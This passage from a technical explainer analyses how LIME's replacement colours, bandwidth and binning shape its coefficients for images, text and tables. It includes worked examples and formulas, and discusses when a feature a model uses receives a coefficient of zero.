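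Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formula by running LIME on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They set the threshold to 0.5, replaced superpixels with black, drew 1,000 samples with the default ridge penalty, and repeated each explanation five times. Their slides show a handwritten 9 divided into eight superpixels, first with a shape inside one superpixel and then with a shape that crosses two. The coefficients agreed with the exact formula in each case.

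The rule of thumb $1/2^{m-1}$ is less accurate when an image has only eight superpixels. At the default bandwidth, the exact formula then gives each superpixel in a two-part shape a coefficient of 0.59, and each in a three-part shape 0.35, while the rule gives 0.5 and 0.25. The three coefficients of 0.35 add up to slightly more than 1, not 0.75. Superpixels outside a two-part shape get 0.002 instead of zero. With 65 superpixels, the coefficients for two-part and three-part shapes are 0.51 and 0.26, close to the rule.

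With a replacement other than black, $m$ counts only the superpixels whose replacement turns the detector off. If a superpixel's mean colour is brighter than the threshold, filling it with that colour leaves the detector on, so the superpixel gets no credit even if it contains most of the shape. If no superpixel's replacement turns the detector off, the detector fires on every sample and all coefficients are zero.

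A pixel of the shape can also be dark in $\xi$ while the rest of its superpixel is bright. Suppose the shape is that one pixel, with a value of 0.3, and the superpixel's mean is 0.6. The detector then fires only when LIME replaces the superpixel, so $f(x)=1-z_j$ and the coefficient is $-1$. This result is sensible, since the original pixels keep the detector off. Garreau and Mardaoui exclude this case from their main text, on the grounds that superpixels are fairly uniform, and treat it in the appendix.

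### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, $f(x)=\sum_u\lambda_ux_u$. For a colour image, the sum also runs over the three colour channels. Let $\bar\xi$ be the replacement image and $J_j$ the set of pixels in superpixel $j$. A pixel $u$ in $J_j$ has the value $\xi_u$ when the superpixel is on and $\bar\xi_u$ when it is off, so

$$x_u=\bar\xi_u+z_j(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

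Multiplying by $\lambda_u$ and adding up over all pixels gives

$$f(x)=f(\bar\xi)+\sum_{j=1}^d z_j\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

The output is additive in the zeros and ones, so without a ridge penalty LIME returns exactly

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u),\qquad \beta_0=f(\bar\xi).$$

This holds at every bandwidth, as it does for any additive model. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same formula using the $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ values. The intercept and the coefficients add up to $f(\xi)$, so the surrogate's prediction for $\xi$ is also exact. They compare LIME with integrated gradients, another explanation method, by applying the formula to a linear approximation of a smooth network.

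A four-pixel image illustrates the formula. The left superpixel has pixel values 0.9 and 0.7, and the model gives both a weight of 1. The right superpixel has pixel values 0.6 and 0.2, with weights of 2 and $-1$. The model's output is $0.9+0.7+1.2-0.2=2.6$.

Under black replacement, $\bar\xi_u=0$ everywhere. The left coefficient is $0.9+0.7=1.6$ and the right one is $1.2-0.2=1.0$. Under mean replacement, the left superpixel becomes 0.8 throughout and the right one 0.4. The left coefficient is now $0.1-0.1=0$, and the right one is $2(0.2)-1(-0.2)=0.6$. White replacement, with $\bar\xi_u=1$, changes the answer again:

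| Replacement | Intercept | Left superpixel | Right superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Mean colour | 2.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| White | 3.0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 2.6, and each describes the model correctly. With black as the replacement, the left superpixel contributes more than the right one. It contributes nothing when replaced with its own mean colour, and a negative amount when replaced with white. Its importance to the prediction is therefore not defined until a replacement is specified, even for a linear model with four pixels.

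The zero in the middle row follows from a general rule. If a linear model's weights inside a superpixel all equal $\lambda$, mean replacement gives the superpixel a coefficient of $\lambda\sum_{u\in J_j}(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$, which is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. For any weights, the coefficient is the number of pixels in the superpixel times the covariance, within the superpixel, between the weights and the pixel values. Default LIME's coefficients therefore reflect a linear model's use of the detail inside a superpixel but not its use of the superpixel's overall colour. A model that measures the brightness of the whole picture gets a coefficient of zero for every superpixel. Quickshift segmentation makes this worse because it groups similar pixels together, which leaves little detail inside a superpixel.

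LIME with black replacement also cannot detect the influence of superpixels that are already black, as a second MNIST experiment shows. Garreau and Mardaoui used a linear model whose weights grow towards the lower right corner and explained its output for a handwritten 0 divided into six superpixels. Over five runs, the coefficients matched the formula. One superpixel in the region of large weights got a coefficient of zero because its pixels were already black, so replacing them left the image unchanged. Such a replacement cannot change the output of any model, linear or not. A digit classifier may well rely on the empty centre of a 0 to tell it from an 8, but LIME with black replacement could not show this.

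### What to put in the gap

The same problem arises with deep networks, which are not linear, when a replacement resembles the original. In *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, Chaves looked for photographs where default LIME fails for this reason. She compared 5,500 ImageNet photographs with their mean-colour versions by eye and tested about 100 suspicious ones. She also tested the 300 images closest to their replacements. Together, in the two searches, she found 12 failures on the network InceptionV3.

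One of the 12 images shows a dark tarantula on a light background, with the spider almost entirely inside one superpixel. Switching that superpixel off fills it with its mean colour, which is nearly black. This leaves a black silhouette, and "tarantula" stays among the network's five most likely classes. The "on" and "off" means are too close for default LIME to highlight the spider. When Chaves instead filled the superpixel with the average colour of its neighbours, the spider almost disappeared, and none of the top five classes was a spider.

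These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often the default fails. Chaves also compared three versions of LIME on 500 correctly classified photographs by removing the highest-ranked superpixels one by one and measuring how fast the network's confidence fell. Default LIME did about as well as a version that fills each gap with a median of the neighbouring colours, and only slightly worse than one that uses a generative network.

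Using one fill colour for the whole image also has drawbacks. Chaves reports that when Agarwal and Nguyen filled rectangular superpixels with grey, the network assigned about a fifth of the perturbed samples to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). If the network classifies the samples as puzzles, its outputs for the original class may reveal little about the object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), LIME explanations of ResNet-50 made by blacking out pixels were indistinguishable from random ones on a test that removes the top-ranked features.

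Yet black can also work better than the mean colour. Rashid and colleagues explained a picture of an indigo bunting, which ResNet-50 recognised with 99% confidence. The network's outputs on the perturbed samples covered the whole range from low to high with black replacement, but mostly stayed near the top with mean replacement. The network still recognised the bird with half of the 84 superpixels blurred, so the regression had little variation to fit.

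For some images, no replacement colour hides the object. Garreau and Mardaoui's slides include a photograph of a sticking plaster that InceptionV3 labels "Band_Aid" with 25% confidence, and default LIME misses the plaster. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fixed rules for choosing the replacement colour on a picture from this class, and LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them. The superpixel has the outline of a plaster, so it still looks like one whatever colour LIME paints it.

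Their own method fills the gaps with LaMa, an *inpainting* network that generates plausible content for missing parts of an image, and it does rank the plaster first. The method also enlarges each gap by a few pixels, because LaMa could otherwise use traces of an object at the gap's edge to paint the object back in. This happened with three rose hips in one example, and enlarging the gap by eight pixels removed them and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence.

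Lindl and colleagues also compared perturbed samples with real photographs, using a standard distance between their InceptionV3 features, where a lower score means the samples are closer to real photographs. Samples filled by LaMa scored 6.7, compared with 30.5 for mean colours and 56.5 for an older inpainting network. A low score is good evidence that the samples look natural, but not that the object is gone, because samples with repainted rose hips would also score well.

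When LaMa fills in the removed superpixels, only some of the theoretical results still apply. LaMa computes each perturbed image from the original and the set of gaps, so the model's output is still a function of the zeros and ones in $z$. At a large bandwidth, a superpixel's coefficient can therefore still be read as the average output with that superpixel on minus the average with it off. The formula for linear models no longer applies, because even a linear model's output is not additive in $z$ when what LaMa paints into one gap depends on which other superpixels are missing.

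## How does the bandwidth change the explanation?

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly a perturbed sample's weight falls as more of its features are removed. If the model is additive in the features, the bandwidth has no effect on the limit coefficients. If features interact, the bandwidth can change the size, order and sign of the coefficients.

In tabular LIME, the bandwidth acts only through the matching probability, the chance that each other column keeps its bin in the two means that a coefficient compares:

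$$q=\frac{1}{1+(p-1)\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}} .$$

With four bins, $q$ rises from 0.25 at an infinitely large bandwidth towards 1 as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. For a table with ten columns, this means the following:

| $\nu$ | $q$ | Average number of columns outside the bins of $\xi$ | Share of total weight on samples that keep all ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.000001 |
| 2.37 (default) | 0.27 | 7.3 | 0.000002 |
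| 1 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

At the default bandwidth, LIME's weights have little effect. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which proposes a nonlinear alternative to LIME's surrogate, also argues that the default is too wide to count as local.

A very wide bandwidth has a consequence that is easy to miss. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that the coefficient then becomes

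$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ in the bin of }\xi_j]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\Big).$$

This formula depends on $\xi$ only through the bin of column $j$, so the lender's income coefficient would be the same for a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with equal incomes, however strongly the model combines age with income. This also explains the misleading coefficients in the plateau example, where a very large bandwidth gives the second column a coefficient of 0.25 both on the plateau at $(7,7)$ and far from it at $(-7,7)$. At $\nu=0.5$, the coefficient is 0.71 at $(7,7)$ and 0.10 at $(-7,7)$.

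### Which models respond to the bandwidth

Let $g(z)$ be the model's average output over samples with the same zeros and ones. The bandwidth does not affect $g$, because all these samples have the same weight. With two columns, we can always write

$$g(z)=a_0+a_1z_1+a_2z_2+a_{12}z_1z_2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \beta_1=a_1+a_{12}\,q .$$

The coefficient is linear in $q$, with slope equal to the interaction $a_{12}$. For an additive model $a_{12}=0$, so the bandwidth does not affect the coefficient. Three small models show what can happen when $a_{12} \neq 0$. In each model, both columns get the same coefficient.

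| Model | Coefficient | Very large $\nu$ | Default for two columns ($\nu=1.06$) | $\nu$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both columns match $\xi$ | $q$ | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1 if at least one matches | $1-q$ | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0 |
| $3z_1z_2-z_1-z_2$ | $3q-1$ | −0.25 | 0.03 | 2 |

The last model returns 1 if both columns match, −1 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Starting from $\xi$, moving either column out of its bin lowers the output from 1 to −1, so a narrow bandwidth gives a positive coefficient. But if the second column has left its bin, a match in the first lowers the output from 0 to −1. With a wide bandwidth this case is more common, and the coefficient is negative. The sign changes at $q=1/3$, which for four bins means $\nu=1/\sqrt{2\ln 1.5}\approx1.11$.

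The default bandwidth for two columns is just below this value. If the table gains a third column that the model ignores, the default rises to 1.30 and both coefficients fall to −0.07. With ten columns, they are −0.20. The ignored columns correctly get coefficients of zero, but adding them reverses the sign of the other coefficients because the default grows with the number of columns, $d$. *Looking Deeper* gives the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ instead of $0.75\sqrt d$, which makes the coefficients −0.05 even with two columns.

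With more columns, an interaction among $k$ columns adds its size times $q^{k-1}$ to each of those columns' coefficients. For ten columns at the default bandwidth, a two-column interaction adds 27% of its size and a five-column interaction adds 0.5%. Each coefficient is a polynomial in $q$, so it may change sign more than once as $q$ varies.

Narrowing the bandwidth does not fix every error. In the lender's tree, the age coefficient has the wrong sign because of a split inside the applicant's bin. It stays negative at every bandwidth, going from −0.02 at a very large bandwidth to −0.04 at a very small one.

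### Sign reversals in trained models

Sign reversals also occur in models not designed to produce them. *Looking Deeper* trained a kernel regressor on the Wine data and plotted its first four coefficients over a range of bandwidths, with 100 runs of 1,000 samples. The coefficients settled at fixed values as the bandwidth grew, but the third changed sign before it settled. In a text model, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, close to the default of 0.25.

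*Looking Deeper* calls this worrying because a coefficient whose sign changes with the bandwidth may be large enough to appear among the few that LIME shows. A user would then see that a feature raised the prediction, when LIME with another bandwidth would have shown that it lowered it. Both results can be correct, each for its own mixture of samples, as in the model $3z_1z_2-z_1-z_2$, but the usual display does not show which mixture was used.

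These reversals require an interaction, at least under the default tabular weights. In the simplified variant that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed first, one particular bandwidth could make a LIME coefficient zero even for a linear model.

### What a very small bandwidth measures

Suppose LIME has unlimited samples and we then let $\nu$ go to zero. In a table, $q$ tends to 1, so all the other columns keep their bins in both means. Their difference becomes

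$$\beta_j\to\mathbb E[f(x)\mid\text{all bins kept}]-\mathbb E[f(x)\mid\text{only column }j\text{ leaves its bin}].$$

This is the effect of changing one column while holding the others fixed. It is much closer to what people usually expect from a local explanation, although the change can still be a jump to any other bin, including distant ones.

*Looking Deeper* says instead that every coefficient tends to zero as $\nu\to0$. That cannot be right for the limit coefficients, because the paper's own Corollary 4 gives a linear model's coefficients by a formula without $\nu$. If a coefficient is 6.67 at every positive bandwidth, it cannot approach zero. Theorem 1 does have a form that makes the mistake easy, since its numerator and its denominator both vanish. Take a table with one column, and let $A$ and $B$ be the model's mean outputs inside and outside the bin of $\xi$. With $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$,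 the theorem reduces to

$$\beta_1=\frac{(p-1)\,\varepsilon\,(A-B)}{(p-1)\,\varepsilon}=A-B .$$

The small factor $\varepsilon$ cancels, however small it is.

Still, the paper's plots show coefficients near zero at small bandwidths because of the order of the two limits. A real run fixes $n$ first. Shrinking $\nu$ then makes nearly all the weights negligible, so the ridge penalty pulls the slopes to zero. Without the penalty, the regression would rely on the few samples that happened to lie nearest to $\xi$, and its coefficients would generally be erratic rather than zero.

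The small-bandwidth limit also depends on samples that are rare. With ten columns and four bins, about one sample in 34,000 has at most one column outside the bins of $\xi$, so most runs of 5,000 samples contain none.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, met the same problem with LIME's binning switched off. They explained a random forest trained on wine data and got coefficients of exactly zero at a bandwidth of 0.1. They call this a paradox, because a smaller neighbourhood ought to make the model easier to approximate. They attribute it to LIME drawing its samples without regard to the bandwidth, then discarding most of them through the weights. At a bandwidth of 0.1, almost all the weight fell on the input itself, so the regression had effectively one point and could not learn a slope. Raising the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 also changed the ranking of the features.

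One remedy is to build the weight into the sampling. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) does this for features that are either on or off. It keeps each feature with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all samples equally. With $\sigma^2=2\nu^2$, this is the matching probability $q$ for $p=2$. Without a penalty, both procedures have the same limit, but GLIME's does not waste samples. The same idea works for tables with more bins if each bin is kept with probability $q$ and otherwise replaced by one of the others at random. At $\nu=0.3$, 89% of the samples would then keep all ten bins, compared with one in a million under LIME's own sampling.

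### Documents and images

For text and images, the default bandwidth stays at 0.25 however many features there are. A sample that has lost 90% of them has a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.50 for one that has lost half. To see how local this makes an explanation, we can compare the average share of features that samples lose before and after weighting:

| | Before weighting | After default weighting |
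|---|---|---|
| Table row with 10 columns | 75% | 73% |
| Long document | 50% | 30% |
| Image with 65 superpixels | 50% | 49% |

The same bandwidth clearly affects explanations of text but has almost no effect on those of images with many superpixels. A document's samples include many that are nearly complete, and these can receive larger weights. An image's samples differ little in the proportion of superpixels removed, so they receive similar weights.

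Garreau and Mardaoui describe the cosine distance as the default for images. With that distance and a bandwidth of 0.25, a picture with 10 of its 20 superpixels switched off has a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues instead describe the default as combining this bandwidth with the Euclidean distance, which gives the same picture a weight of about $10^{-70}$. They blame such tiny weights for the instability of LIME's explanations. Their argument is sound for a narrow bandwidth, but it does not apply to the default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

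With unlimited samples, an image coefficient tends to the effect of removing one superpixel as $\nu\to0$:

$$\beta_j\to f(\xi)-f(\xi\text{ with superpixel }j\text{ replaced}).$$

When the bandwidth $\nu$ is very small, the original image has by far the largest weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model there. The images that lack one superpixel have the next largest weights and determine the slopes. With 65 superpixels, however, $\nu$ would have to be about 0.003 before the original counted as much as all the images lacking exactly one superpixel combined. Fair coin flips also produce an image with at most one superpixel missing only about twice in $10^{18}$ draws. It is better to compute these slopes directly, which takes 66 queries.

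Text needs a separate argument, because in the sampling scheme that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse every sample loses at least one word. Let $f_{-j}$ be the output without word $j$ and $f_{-jk}$ the output without words $j$ and $k$. For a very small bandwidth, the surrogate must fit all the documents that lack one word, so $\beta_j=T-f_{-j}$, where $T$ is its prediction for the full document. The one-word deletions leave $T$ open. The two-word deletions, which have the next largest weight, settle it:

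$$T=\text{average over all pairs }j,k\text{ of}\quad f_{-j}+f_{-k}-f_{-jk}.$$

For an additive model, $T$ equals $f(\xi)$ and $\beta_j$ is exactly the effect of deleting word $j$. For other models, $T$ is an extrapolation and may differ slightly from $f(\xi)$.

This limit is far easier to approach than the one for images. In a document with 35 distinct words, about 143 of 5,000 samples (one in 35) lack exactly one word, so a run can come near the limit, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty.

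Whether changing the bandwidth would improve the explanation depends on the model. When a model needs ten particular words out of a document's 100 distinct ones, LIME gives each of the ten a coefficient of only 0.045 at a very large bandwidth. At a very small bandwidth, each coefficient is 0.99, because deleting any one of the ten words reduces the output to zero.

The tree built on "food", "about" and "everything" behaves in the opposite way, because deleting any single word doesn't change its output when all three are present. In such a review with 29 distinct words, every word's coefficient approaches 0.005 as $\nu\to0$, even for words the tree doesn't use. At $\nu=0.05$, the exact formula still gives "food" about 0.17 and the other two words 0.08 each, compared with about 0.56 and 0.20 at the default bandwidth.

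For linear models on TF-IDF values, Mardaoui and Garreau found that raising the bandwidth to 0.35 changed little, but at 0.05 their approximation $\beta_j\approx1.36\,a_j\phi(\xi)_j$ was too large in absolute value. They suspected both the large-bandwidth assumption and the ridge penalty. The bandwidth assumption alone is enough to make the approximation too large. Deleting only word $j$ from the document lowers the output by exactly $a_j\phi(\xi)_j$, apart from small changes in the other words' values, so the factor falls from 1.36 towards 1 as the bandwidth shrinks.

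### Choosing a bandwidth

Two of Garreau's papers differ somewhat on the default bandwidth. *Looking Deeper* recommends large bandwidths, to avoid the region where coefficients vanish or change sign, and calls the tabular default satisfactory because $\nu^2$ grows in proportion to $d$. Mardaoui and Garreau write that they know of no principled way to choose $\nu$ for text, and that the default seems unsatisfactory in many respects.

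The advice to use a large bandwidth is reasonable as protection against noise and the ridge penalty, but a column's coefficient then reflects almost nothing of how that column acts in combination with the other values of $\xi$. A large bandwidth also doesn't prevent a misleading sign. In the model $3z_1z_2-z_1-z_2$, it obscures what a single change to $\xi$ would do.

Later authors have mostly looked for ways to choose the bandwidth automatically. *OptiLIME* (2020), by Visani, Bagli and Chesani, looks for the bandwidth that best balances how well the surrogate fits the model against how much the explanation varies between runs. Gaudel and colleagues recommend the bandwidth with the highest $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In their tests on models with known important features, explanations recovered those features best where $R^2$ peaked.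 They also found that the best bandwidth can differ between inputs. For three inputs to a deep network that classifies time series, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

A good fit is useful evidence for a bandwidth, but it isn't enough to choose one. For the "food" tree at a tiny bandwidth, the surrogate correctly predicts 1 for every one-word deletion, so its error is practically zero, but its coefficients are uninformative. Preferring larger bandwidths is no safer as a general rule. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), smaller bandwidths more clearly recovered the structure built into the data. According to the paper, there is no accepted criterion for choosing the bandwidth on real data, where the true structure is unknown.

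*BayLIME* (2020), a Bayesian version of LIME, describes the usual practice as trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense, and warns that this invites bias. A user who keeps the explanation that looks most plausible may discard one that would have exposed a fault in the model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists tuning the width among LIME's significant difficulties, especially with many features.

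*Green LIME* (2025), which tries to reduce the number of model queries, uses the widths from the *OptiLIME* procedure but notes that finding them takes repeated, inefficient runs of LIME. Some of this work is avoidable because LIME's standard sampling does not depend on $\nu$. A user can keep the model's outputs, recompute only the weights and the regression for each bandwidth, and plot every coefficient against the bandwidth without querying the model again. The plot shows whether a coefficient keeps its sign over the whole range or only near the default. At narrow bandwidths, the curves will be unreliable for tables with many columns and for most images, because the samples close to the explained instance are missing.

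## When does a feature the model uses receive a coefficient of zero?

In tabular LIME, a limit coefficient is a difference between two averages, so it is zero whenever the averages are equal. They are equal if the model does not use the column, but they can also be equal because of where the bin edges lie or which bandwidth LIME uses, even when the model depends heavily on the column. With images and text, every coefficient is also zero if no perturbed sample changes the model's output.

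### A critical bandwidth in the simplified variant

Garreau and von Luxburg found the first misleading zero in their simplified variant, where the training data are Gaussian and the weights use the true Euclidean distance between $x$ and $\xi$. Take a single column with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\xi$ stand for the input's value in it. Multiplying the Gaussian density by the weight gives another Gaussian, with mean

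$$\tilde\mu=\frac{\nu^2\mu+\sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This weighted mean is close to $\mu$ when the bandwidth is wide and close to $\xi$ when it is narrow.

For a linear model with slope $a$, the coefficient is $a$ times the gap between the column's weighted average inside the bin of $\xi$ and its weighted average outside. Since $\tilde\mu$ is a mixture of these two averages, they are equal exactly when the inside average is $\tilde\mu$. A bell curve cut off at the bin's edges $q_-$ and $q_+$ keeps its mean only if both cuts are equally far from its centre. The coefficient is therefore zero when the bin is centred on the weighted mean:

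$$\frac{\nu^2\mu+\sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{q_-+q_+}2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nu^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{2\xi-q_--q_+}{q_-+q_+-2\mu}.$$

With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674. For $\xi=0.5$ the formula gives $\nu^2=0.326/0.674\approx0.48$, so the critical bandwidth is about 0.69. Around it, the coefficient behaves as follows:

| $\nu$ | Weighted mean $\tilde\mu$ | Multiplier of $a$ |
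|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| very large | 0 | 0.43 |

The coefficient changes sign at the critical bandwidth. With a very narrow bandwidth, the only samples outside the bin with appreciable weight lie just above 0.674, the edge nearer to $\xi$. Their feature values are higher than those inside the bin, so a feature with a positive slope gets a negative coefficient.

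Garreau and von Luxburg tested the result on $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with ten columns, 10,000 samples and 20 repetitions. At a bandwidth of $\nu=1$, the coefficients of the two columns in use were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were zero up to noise. The two slopes have the same size, so the difference in the size of the coefficients comes from the multipliers. At $\nu=0.53$, the second coefficient disappeared but the first did not, so a user could not have told from the coefficients that the model uses the second column and ignores the other eight.

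They warn that this can happen by accident or on purpose. Someone who wanted to hide a column could choose a bandwidth that makes its coefficient zero, but only for some inputs. The formula gives a positive $\nu^2$ only if the bin's midpoint lies between $\mu$ and $\xi$. The two outermost bins extend to infinity and have no midpoint, so with quartile bins $\xi$ must be in the outer half of one of the two inner bins. About 24% of values drawn from the Gaussian meet this condition.

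The critical bandwidth in these bins is also at most $\sigma$, which it reaches when $\xi$ is at the bin's outer edge. If the columns are scaled to $\sigma=1$, LIME's default bandwidth of $0.75\sqrt d$ exceeds this maximum when there are two or more columns. In this variant, a column that a linear model uses can therefore receive a coefficient of zero only at bandwidths narrower than the default.

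### Central bins under the default weights

Under the default weights, the number of bins can remove a column. The linear formula from *Looking Deeper* is equivalent to

$$\beta_j=a_j\,\frac{p}{p-1}\big(\mu_{jb^*}-\bar\mu_j\big),$$

where $\mu_{jb^*}$ is the average of LIME's draws from the bin of $\xi$ and $\bar\mu_j$ is the mean of these averages over all $p$ bins. With quantile bins, $\bar\mu_j$ is roughly the column's mean. The coefficient is zero if the average in the bin of $\xi$ equals $\bar\mu_j$, however steep the slope.

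Suppose a column is uniform on $[-10,10]$ and $\xi_j=1$. With four bins, the multiplier is 3.33, as before. With five bins, $\xi_j$ falls in the bin from −2 to 2, where the average is 0, so the multiplier is 0. An input at 1.9 also gets a multiplier of 0, but one at 2.1 falls in the next bin and gets a multiplier of 5.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* demonstrates this for a linear model of ten such columns, using 5,000 samples, the default bandwidth and 100 runs. For the same model and input, LIME returned clearly nonzero coefficients with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five, as the formula predicts. The paper argues that changing the discretization should not erase a meaningful feature.

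In a linear model, changing the bandwidth can neither produce nor remove this zero. In column $j$, the default weights depend on whether a sample falls outside the bin of $\xi$, but not on how far outside, so a narrower bandwidth does not change the average value of the samples outside that bin.

This also explains why the 2020 variant behaves differently. Its weights favour values close to $\xi$, so the averages shift as $\nu$ changes, and this produces the critical bandwidth. *Looking Deeper* suggests instead that the critical bandwidth arises mainly because the variant uses one mean and one spread for all bins. But the uniform column has one even when each bin has its own mean. With four bins, $\xi_j=4$ and true-distance weights, a very large bandwidth gives a multiplier of 3.33. A very small one compares 4 with values just above the edge at 5 and gives −1, so the multiplier must be zero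 somewhere in between.

*Looking Deeper* proposes a distance that depends on more than the zeros and ones, which could reduce the artifacts from distant bumps. But such a distance could also bring back critical bandwidths for linear models.

A feature can receive a nonzero coefficient even in a central bin. If the model uses $x_j^2$ instead of $x_j$, the middle of the five bins gets a coefficient of −40, because the square is much lower there than elsewhere. With a step function, the coefficient can also be zero in a bin outside the centre. In the lender's decision tree, half of the ages drawn from inside the applicant's bin exceed the split at 35, compared with two thirds of those from outside. If the tree split at about 33 instead, the two shares would be equal and the age coefficient would be zero, even though dropping below the split would still lower the tree's output for this applicant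 by 0.3.

When features interact, the choice of bandwidth can make a coefficient zero even under the default weights. Any coefficient that changes sign as the bandwidth varies must pass through zero, as the coefficient of "came" does in Mardaoui and Garreau's text model. At a very small bandwidth, features that can substitute for each other can also receive coefficients of zero.

### A detector that does not fire

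Suppose a shape detector checks for a shape of 100 pixels, of which 99 are bright in $\xi$ and one is dark, so the detector returns 0. If LIME replaces superpixels with black, the dark pixel stays dark in every perturbed sample, whether or not its superpixel is replaced. The detector therefore returns 0 for every sample, and all coefficients are zero.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for any replacement that leaves a dark pixel of the shape below the threshold. LIME gives the same explanation whether the image lacks one pixel of the shape or all 100, and it would give that explanation for a model that always returns 0. These zeros are accurate in the sense that no superpixel in the image contributes to the output, but someone who asks why the detector failed can't tell from them which part of the shape is missing.

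Mean-colour replacement sometimes reveals which part of the shape is missing. Suppose the shape spans two superpixels. In the first, the shape's pixels are bright, but the mean colour is below the threshold. In the second, one pixel of the shape is dark, but the mean colour is above the threshold. The detector then returns 1 exactly when LIME keeps the first superpixel and replaces the second, so $f(x)=z_1(1-z_2)$. At a large bandwidth, the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5. The negative coefficient correctly identifies the superpixel with the dark pixel, but LIME's usual image display highlights only superpixels with positive coefficients, so most users would not see it.

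Text LIME has the same limitation, because it can only delete words. If a model returns 1 only when a review contains both "great" and "service", and the review being explained contains "great" but not "service", no deletion will make the output 1. "Great" therefore gets a coefficient of zero, and "service" does not appear in the explanation, since LIME assigns coefficients only to words in the document.

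Tabular LIME does better because it replaces values instead of removing them. In the plateau example, the model returns 0 at $(4,7)$, but some of LIME's samples land on the plateau. The first column's coefficient of −0.11 shows that its current value keeps the output low, but doesn't show which other range would raise it.

### Exact zeros and small coefficients

On tabular data, LIME correctly gives a coefficient of zero to a column the model does not use. On images, a superpixel identical to its replacement also gets zero, whether or not the model relies on it. The coefficient alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the model uses a feature.

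How often exact cancellation occurs depends mostly on the binning. With five bins and independent, perfectly symmetric columns, $\xi$ has a one in five chance of falling in the central bin of each column. For a linear model with ten columns, LIME then gives a coefficient of zero to two of them on average, and to at least one for 89% of inputs. The experiment in which all ten coefficients were zero is far less typical, because a random input falls into all ten central bins only about once in ten million draws.

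Real columns are rarely symmetric, so an exact zero requires a coincidence. But a small coefficient can also mislead, because LIME usually shows users only the largest few coefficients and leaves out the rest.

The default of four bins gives some protection against a zero coefficient when columns are symmetric. For a uniform column, the multiplier in an inner bin is a third of that in an outer bin. With deciles, the multiplier in the two middle bins is only a ninth of that in the outermost bins. Skewed columns are less predictable. The mean of a right-skewed column, such as income, often lies between the median and the third quartile, a default bin that contains a quarter of the training data.

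This can easily reverse a ranking. Consider a credit score that adds one point per thousand of income and one point per year of age. With the same skewed incomes as before, averaging 18, 35, 56 and 130 in the four bins, the applicant who earns 52 again gets an income coefficient of −5. Let the average ages in the four bins be 25, 35, 47 and 64. At 37, the applicant falls into the second age bin, so

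$$\beta_{\text{age}}=35-\tfrac13(25+47+64)\approx-10.3 .$$

Between the lowest and highest bins, income changes the average score by 112 points and age changes it by only 39, but the coefficients make age appear to matter twice as much as income. If the top bin's average income were 115 instead of 130, the income coefficient would be exactly zero.

The coefficient of −5 correctly shows that this applicant's income bin is close to average, but not how much the model relies on income.

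In the 2020 variant, a multiplier near zero is also more common than one of exactly zero. In the example with $\xi=0.5$, the multiplier stays within about 0.05 of zero for bandwidths from 0.6 to 0.8. Over the same range, a column with $\xi=1$, in the outermost bin, has a multiplier between 0.8 and 1, so the column with $\xi=0.5$ would need a slope at least sixteen times as large to rank equally.

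To check a suspicious zero, the user can first see whether the model returned the same output for every sample, as the silent detector does. If so, the perturbations never affected the model, and the coefficients give no information about what it uses. If the outputs vary, the user can change the number of bins and run LIME again. An unused column's coefficient stays at zero up to noise, whereas one that was zero because of a central bin will usually become nonzero. A simpler check is to vary the column while holding the applicant's other values fixed. Any change in the output proves that the model uses the column, but a constant output does not prove that the model ignores it, because the column may matter only in combination with other values.

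## How do LIME's coefficients compare with gradients and Shapley values?

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as a feature moves slightly away from its value in $\xi$. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline output, according to a rule from cooperative game theory. LIME's default coefficients are more like Shapley values because they measure the effect of replacing a feature's value with other values. They therefore depend on the replacements as well as on the model's slope. On tabular data, LIME's coefficients approximate gradients only if the user turns off binning.

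### Slopes and bins

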